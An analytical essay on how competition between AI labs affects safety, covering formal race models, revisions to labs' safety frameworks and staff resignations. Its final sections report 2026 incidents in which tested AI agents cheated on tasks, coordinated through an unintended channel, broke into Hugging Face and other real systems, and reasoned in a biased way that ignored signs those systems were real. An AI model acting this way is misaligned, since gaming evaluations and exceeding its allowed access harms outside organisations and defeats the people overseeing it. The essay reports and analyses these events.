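Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 shows that a legal right to remove someone may have little practical force. The board had the right to fire him, but most of the directors who did so soon lost their own seats. An independent review later found that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety.

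Fried and Reiter conclude instead that guardians who answer to nobody can harm their own cause. They compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors announced in 2021 that they would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving that partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream. They write that some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. They also doubt that guardians at one or two labs do society much good, because other companies will rush to take any profitable opportunity those labs give up.

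### Fewer developers, more concentrated power

Merging the leading labs into one project would end the race among them and might leave more time and money for safety. It would also remove the rivals that stop any one group from having exclusive access to the best AI. There might be nobody outside the project who knew enough to check its models for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces would depend on a single AI supplier.

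Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but that its effect on the race with China is unclear. The United States might slow down without domestic competition or speed up by pooling its compute, and China might speed up in response. The essay tentatively concludes that merging projects would be bad because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly argues that several projects could remove much of the danger of a single dominant one.

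The case against merging labs is strongest if they can agree to slow down without merging, or if a government can make them all slow down. It is weaker if competition makes careful development impossible, because several separate labs would then each have a chance of losing control of their AI. If a government did create a single project, Forethought would want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and several companies to sell access to its models. These conditions would preserve some of the checks that competition now provides, but they would be hardest to impose in the kind of emergency most likely to lead to such a project.

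## Why racing could make developers less careful

A single project would solve the problem of racing only if competition makes developers less careful. Much of the argument that it does relies on formal models. These models can show which assumptions are needed for a race to make developers careless, and which changes would then help, but they can't show how careful real labs are.

### Trading safety for speed

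*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing that disaster.

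Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team loses if a rival wins. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. To overtake, the second team must be less safe than the leader by more than *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win with a safety just below *s* − *D*, which is also what it can expect to gain by winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. The second team therefore holds back as long as

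(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes or lets the leader win. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from letting the leader win, so it would overtake.

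| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |

In this model, the leader would choose complete safety if it had no rival, and it takes risks only because of the team behind it. The last row is the most worrying for today's industry, because the top American labs are only a few months apart. Their closeness makes it harder for any one of them to dominate, but in this model it also makes them take more risks. If two teams are exactly level, safety falls to zero even if they barely mind losing. That result is too extreme to believe, and it occurs because teams in the model can trade away any amount of safety for speed.

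Lower enmity makes the leader safer, and teams can lower it by agreeing to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such an agreement to the model. Every team promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If each team promises half and values the donations as highly as its own profits, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example above, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. But a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying.

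### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of their formulas when enmity is 0.5 and capability varies between 0 and 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
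| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in all three rows, partly because the top two teams are likely to be closer together in a larger field. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

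Information about who is ahead raises the risk because a team can tell when cutting corners would work. If a team knows it is just behind the leader, a small cut in safety can guarantee a win, whereas the same cut only slightly improves the chances of a team that knows nothing about its position. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it can be safer for teams to keep their capabilities secret, though they accept that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

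### When rivals can respond to each other

Each team in that model makes one decision and can't change it, but real labs can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this in a model of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, from a complete stop to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at top speed. Neither firm is in danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

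When that risk is low, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its behaviour alone. At moderate levels, both racing and lasting joint pacing are stable. At high levels, only joint pacing is stable.

An example with invented numbers shows where the dividing lines come from. Suppose that developing at top speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, and that its rival doing the same lowers them by 10% a year. Suppose also that the safety threshold rises at half of top speed and that the risk above it is constant.

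- If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains half of the 10-point difference, or 5% a year. When the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%, both firms prefer the race.
- If the rival never slows down, a firm slightly ahead of it can still remove the danger for a while by slowing to the threshold's speed until the rival catches up. This costs half of 20%, or 10% a year, so it is worth doing only if the yearly risk is above 10%.

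Between 5% and 10%, both firms would rather pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. If safety research sped up until the threshold rose at 80% of top speed, the 5% and 10% dividing lines would fall to 2% and 4%. Better safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm that paces gives up less growth.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival never does earns only about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. Even this small loss is enough to keep the race going.

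In the model, a large enough danger can stop a race without any government, but it has to be large from a firm's point of view. A disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so in the example above, both firms would race at a 4% yearly risk of human extinction. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also took society's losses into account. How late the firms start also matters. A leader far above the safety threshold won't wait for safety to catch up, because it would lose too much growth and the danger would continue in the meantime.

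*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much gloomier conclusion that both sides race. It assumes that the first to reach AGI gains decisive dominance over the second. A catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it does not affect each side's choice between racing and letting the other win. Each side decides only on its fear of coming second.

The two models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint changes what the other does. Slowing down achieves little if a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, but it can make both sides safer if the rival would slow down too. Many advocates of racing assume the first case and treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It also warns readers not to put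 much weight on the payoffs in such games beyond how they rank the outcomes.

### Hidden models and lack of trust

Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice at once that a lab has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, and assume that each firm sees only what the other has deployed. If the delay is six months and the safety threshold rises at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races can gain three months' worth of work at top speed before its rival can react. When the risk is low, pacing fails with any delay. At middling levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, and at high enough levels it can last with any delay.

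One proposed remedy is to have outside evaluators such as METR track progress inside the labs. This would shorten the delay and give a firm less to gain by cheating.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race between two firms in which a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger of going further outgrows the profits, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

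The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Suppose each firm suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops. With little trust, every stable outcome ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second.

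Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. If they meant it, the labs are in the middle region, where the problem is getting everyone to pause together. However, neither gave anything up by saying so.

These results on information are consistent with those of Armstrong and his co-authors. In the older model, a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety and no later chance to respond, whereas in the newer models, a firm that sees its rival keeping to a safe pace has a reason to do the same. Publishing who is ahead could therefore do harm even where checking that firms are keeping an agreement helps, although in practice it may be hard to check this without also revealing who is ahead.

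### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI labs. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, while 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

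A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all the labs hoped to gain. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability better prepared, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but arriving early wins nothing extra | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
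| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint gains. It nearly stops capability research, but the labs still finish eventually because their compute doubles every six months. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe stays close to one in two.

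Racing labs move faster than they would under the common rule for two reasons. First, they compete for a commercial prize. A lab that arrives early improves its own odds and worsens everyone else's, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the extra speed this competition causes. Second, they share the hazard. Each lab considers only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest.

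In the second row of the table, Gan removes the contest but keeps the shared hazard. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is about 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. That share depends on which force Gan removes first, so it doesn't measure how much of the problem the contest causes. If Gan instead starts by making each lab count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total improvement.

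The contest and the shared hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be counted, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

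### What Gan's results depend on

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example, and they are the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce that share. This is partly why the contest looks so important. Impatience and the shared hazard couldn't explain such a fast race, so the contest had to account for the rest.

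The model's 69-month figure depends heavily on how much safety research achieves. In the main case, a year of such research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Gan chose this rate to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a strict safety regime would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety knowledge didn't grow, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. Whether slowing AI would help therefore depends on how much safety researchers would get done in the extra time.

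The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact numbers. If the race takes 36 months instead of 18, a common rule lengthens it to 84 months and still removes most of the risk. But the model can't explain every race. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no level of competition leads labs to choose the research share that Gan assumed.

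### Open source, pledges and the White House accord

In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capability, labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without one. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also moves every other lab forward, so each has a reason to take the whole danger into account.

Real open-source releases differ greatly from the model's assumptions. They come late, labs keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is public. The model also covers only the danger of AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, not deliberate misuse. Publishing everything would give criminals and hostile governments the same abilities as the labs, so this result is not a good argument for releasing the most dangerous models.

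One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule for all three labs. If one lab slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two still spend 35% of their compute on research, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but not speed. He finds that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. Audits could reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work, but the labs would give up some of the added safety to go faster. If every lab had to use 25% of its compute for safety, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from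 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

This criticism is partly fair, because an accord that doesn't address speed gives labs no new reason to slow down. But the model leaves out how well auditors detect problems and what a company would do if an audit found its AI system unsafe. These figures therefore understate the value of an audit that would lead a lab to withdraw a dangerous system.

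### Why firms might race at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

Beyond a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an interview with the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how the head of a lab can sincerely warn about AI and still build it as fast as possible, and why a company might want rules that bind everyone, itself included.

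In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on precautions, so limiting compute there could make AGI less safe. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also help by making private competitors more cautious. But limiting the number of competitors would leave fewer firms to check one another's power.

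The models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. His main case falls exactly on the boundary between the two, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

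### When regulation helps

Even if racing makes developers less careful, a safety rule may not help. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy the most successful ones. Careless developers work faster than careful ones but may lose everything in a setback.

Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short, so the final prize matters much more than any income along the way. If everyone is careless, they reach the prize 1.5 times as quickly but keep it only if they avoid a setback. On average, they do better than if everyone were careful when 1.5 times the chance of avoiding a setback is more than 1, which means the risk of a setback is below 33%. But a careless developer competing with a careful one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, so carelessness spreads by imitation whenever the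 risk is below 78%.

| Risk of a setback from being careless | What is best for the developers as a group | What spreads by imitation | Effect of a rule requiring care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed | Harmful, because it delays the benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Speed | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Care | Care | Unnecessary |

Adding competitors widens the middle range, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer who wins. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than a distant prize, developers may instead be more careful than is good for them as a group. Regulators would then do better to encourage some risks.

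These thresholds would be dangerous as a guide to policy on superintelligence, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers gain and leave out harm to everyone else. Few people would accept a 30% chance of a catastrophe that killed bystanders, even if the developers came out ahead on average. The useful lesson is that the case for regulation depends on how large the risk is and how near the finish seems, and people who disagree about regulation often disagree about those facts.

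### What follows from logic and what from the chosen numbers

These models all assume that speed improves a developer's chance of winning something valuable, that precautions slow the developer down, and that the developer doesn't bear all the harm it might cause. If all three assumptions hold, competition gives developers an incentive to take more risk than society would want. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the assumptions or show that something else outweighs this incentive, such as a danger so great that it makes firms stop.

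Other results depend on the model's assumptions. More competitors usually increase the total risk, but they don't always make each lab less careful. Gan finds that if every extra lab adds a separate danger, each lab may slow down as others join, though the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Whether information helps depends on what labs learn and whether they can act on it.

The models' figures, such as a 60% chance of disaster or a takeoff of 69 months, are illustrations, because no one has measured enmity, the strength of the contest or the rate at which safety research reduces danger. A reader can use the models to see whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but not to estimate how large the risk is.

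How much a developer gains by winning may be the easiest assumption to check. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that being first is not always an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and may face clearer rules. In today's market for AI models, coming second still pays well because customers can switch and prices fall quickly. That implies low enmity and less reason to cut corners. But a lab that expects the first superintelligence to decide everything will act as though enmity were close to 1.

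### If safety also helps a product sell

The models mostly represent safety as purely a disadvantage in the race, but Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list several ordinary reasons for a company to be careful. Customers pay more for products they trust, accidents damage a company's reputation, victims can sue, and regulators can step in. Many employees also care about the effects of their work.

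Suppose that, in the first model, half of the work that makes an AI safer also makes it more useful, so each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit. With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If safety work didn't slow a team down at all, the race would give nobody a reason to be careless.

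*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this commercial incentive. Businesses that build products on an AI model lose money when the model causes harm, so they will pay the developer more for a safer one. Competition among these businesses generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This competition is between a developer's customers, whereas the race models are about competition between developers.

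Drug companies also want to reach the market first, yet they don't compete by abandoning safety. Askell and her co-authors think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. The same forces are weaker for AI, for several reasons:

- Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and even its developer may not know.
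- Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.
- A catastrophe could cost far more than any company or insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit loses much of its force.
- If progress is very sudden, a developer might gain a huge advantage before customers or courts could react.

The commercial incentive to make AI safe is much stronger for some risks than for others. A business notices when an AI agent deletes its files or gives its customers wrong answers, and it can switch to another supplier. It has no such experience of an AI escaping human control, and a severe enough catastrophe might leave no market to punish the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should produce considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but that frontier labs neglect research on rare catastrophic ones.

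If the race models are right, competitive pressure would make labs less careful about some things than others. They would keep improving reliability, which helps them sell, and cut back first on precautions that customers can't see, such as slow tests for dangerous abilities or delays before using a new model internally.

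## What labs and people do under competitive pressure

The formal models assume that developers take more risks when a rival might beat them. There is much less evidence on whether people and companies behave this way, and most of it can't separate the effect of a rival from other causes of carelessness.

### An experiment with pairs of rivals

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported one of the few direct tests of how people behave under competitive pressure, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. A race lasted nine rounds on average, but the players didn't know when it would end. The player who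 got further won a prize, and the two split it if they tied.

A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with how often they had played unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who had done so in every round.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people:

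| Possible influence on unsafe choices | Predicted in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum risk of 90% instead of 60% | Yes | No significant difference |
| The player's attitude to risk | Yes | No significant effect |
| The rival played unsafe in the last round | No | Odds of playing unsafe 80–90% higher, for a player who was level and had just played safe |
| The player was ahead | No | Odds 21–26% lower for each step of lead, if both had just played safe |
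| The player's own first choice was unsafe | No | More unsafe choices later, but only marginally significant in the fullest analysis |

The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who plays unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize instead of half of it. That player's risk of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum, or 10% when the maximum is 90% and about 7% when it is 60%, so a single unsafe step is a good bet in both versions.

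The link with the rival's last move is the strongest of the new findings. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. That link was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it disappeared for players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again on new players. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the patterns don't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

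The experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because every player had a rival. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did, so some people might have chosen it even when playing alone.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to companies. The players were individuals making quick decisions for modest sums, while a lab has lawyers, safety staff and months to decide. The players risked only their own earnings, whereas much of the harm from a careless lab could fall on other people. The players could also see whether their rival had just played safe, but labs seldom see each other's precautions. They do see each other's releases, so they may find it easier to copy a rival's speed than its safety measures.

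The game makes it more plausible that people match a rival's risks even when they don't enjoy risk. It also suggests that they match a rival's caution.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Frontier labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions each ability requires. All three leading American labs have written rivals into theirs:

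| Lab and date | What the lab may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make its use of its own protocols depend on others | If other developers don't adopt similar protocols |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its safety requirements | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue without the industry-wide precautions it recommends | If it has no significant lead and some competitors lack strong safety measures |

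OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It promised to announce any such change, check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

Of the labs, Anthropic gave up the biggest safety commitment. In 2023 it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

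Anthropic argues in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened its promise in anticipation of what rivals might do.

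Anthropic's revision of its safety commitment is the clearest documented case of competition weakening such a promise. A weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean weaker precautions, and the same revision introduced regular public risk reports with outside review. A company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for other reasons could also blame competition. Still, Anthropic had more to lose than most companies by admitting that competition had influenced it, because it had built its reputation on caution.

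Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. In other situations, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

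The leader in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors behaves similarly, taking more care the further ahead it is. But Anthropic doesn't specify how large a lead has to be to count as significant, which matters when the top labs are so close together. The question is no longer hypothetical, because in November the company told investors that it had met the threshold for "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models.

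Other revisions had less to do with rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic started requiring a full round of tests every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. In May 2025, it stopped requiring that one set of security measures protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question didn't call for it. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

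### Testing time and late reports

The most direct testimony that competition shortens safety tests comes from 2025. In January, after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week for the reasoning model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough, and the newspaper linked this to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

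Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can check in hours what once took people weeks, but they can't replace a human expert who needs time to discover an ability nobody thought to test for. The sources were anonymous, and labs seldom publish how long they test each model, so outsiders can't tell whether testing times have kept shrinking.

Several safety reports were late or missing in 2025. Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a report and added one the following month. The companies may well have been in a hurry, but they may also have been disorganised or thought the reports unimportant. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish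 a report with each new frontier model, so omitting one now carries a legal risk.

### People who resigned

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit OpenAI. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

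Robinson's criticism is especially significant because he knew how the company produced the documents that outsiders rely on. Both men also gave up well-paid jobs, which makes their statements more credible than praise from people who still work there. But two departures are weak evidence of how common their view is among thousands of employees. A broken culture could also have causes other than a race, such as rapid growth or poor management.

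Current employees have made the link to competition more explicitly. Staff at several labs who signed a petition on pacing said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios). They know the industry well, but their statement doesn't identify any precaution that a lab skipped.

### Agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what investigators found. OpenAI had given the agents a set of cybersecurity problems, some possibly unsolvable, and a great deal of time. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not intended for this, and about 700 took part in the attack. They had already found a way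 to produce answers without solving the problems properly. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could make the answers look legitimate.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had made the break-in public, and OpenAI had contacted the company as a worried customer.

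OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In all four cases, an outside company had built the test and told the model it had no internet access, but had mistakenly left the test connected. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where the model was meant to have internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

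Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, ignoring signs that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to finish their task. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. But the company found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, and no goals beyond their assigned tasks.

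### Whether haste was to blame

These failures fit the prediction that labs under pressure will neglect precautions their customers can't see. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. Anthropic checked only a sample of most test records, and only afterwards. Thorough monitoring is also expensive, so a company could save a lot by leaving most of its tests unmonitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

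But a lab without rivals might have made the same mistakes, since few people had expected agents to behave this way. OpenAI does not blame haste in its published explanations. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined the attack, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The events that led to the attack began in May, so the evaluators didn't examine the period when deadlines or shortcuts would most likely have played a part.

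The best evidence that haste contributed is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If a flaw in a task lets the model earn the reward by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. During a later clean-up, it found problems in more than 10% of the sets of tasks it was using. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings from automated checks.

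To see what such flaws do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations.

Anthropic has shown that it built training tasks too fast to check them all, and that enough flawed tasks can produce this kind of behaviour. It suspects, but has not established, that the flaws contributed to its own incidents. It later looked for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no definite one, and the reasoning did not become more common as training went on. The company doesn't say why it built tasks so quickly. It may have feared falling behind OpenAI, or just had more staff and better tools. Haste plausibly contributed to the incidents, but the evidence doesn't show that rivalry caused the haste.

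### Labs that slowed down

Competition hasn't stopped labs from taking precautions that set back their research. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and it said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI also slowed the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own safety framework required the slowdown. A voluntary rule therefore slowed a leading lab while rivals were close behind.

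The pause followed an embarrassing public failure, which weakens it as evidence of caution. Any company might stop to repair its systems after such a failure, if only to reassure customers and governments. The delay to GPT-6 Astra was also limited, since the model was available to the public by October.

Some of Anthropic's precautions are more informative because they came before the July disclosures:

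- In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of cheating.
- In April it stopped all changes to its main training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them.
- The same spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

A company that cared only about speed would have done none of these things, but they also had commercial benefits. The first two repaired the product itself, a model that cheats is less useful, and a stolen model is worth less to its owner. All three show that a lab will give up some speed when it can see a problem that affects its own interests. This matches the predictions of the theoretical models that include a commercial incentive for safety.

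Labs share some safety work too. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes how the company works with other frontier labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to agree on threats and good practice. The events of July are a better example because OpenAI's disclosure changed what a rival did. It prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then urged other labs to search their own records. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards to follow stricter rules, such as checking before each test that the environment is sealed. Like the players in the experiment, companies may copy a rival's caution as well as its risk-taking, provided they can see that caution.

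### Cheating rates in December 2026

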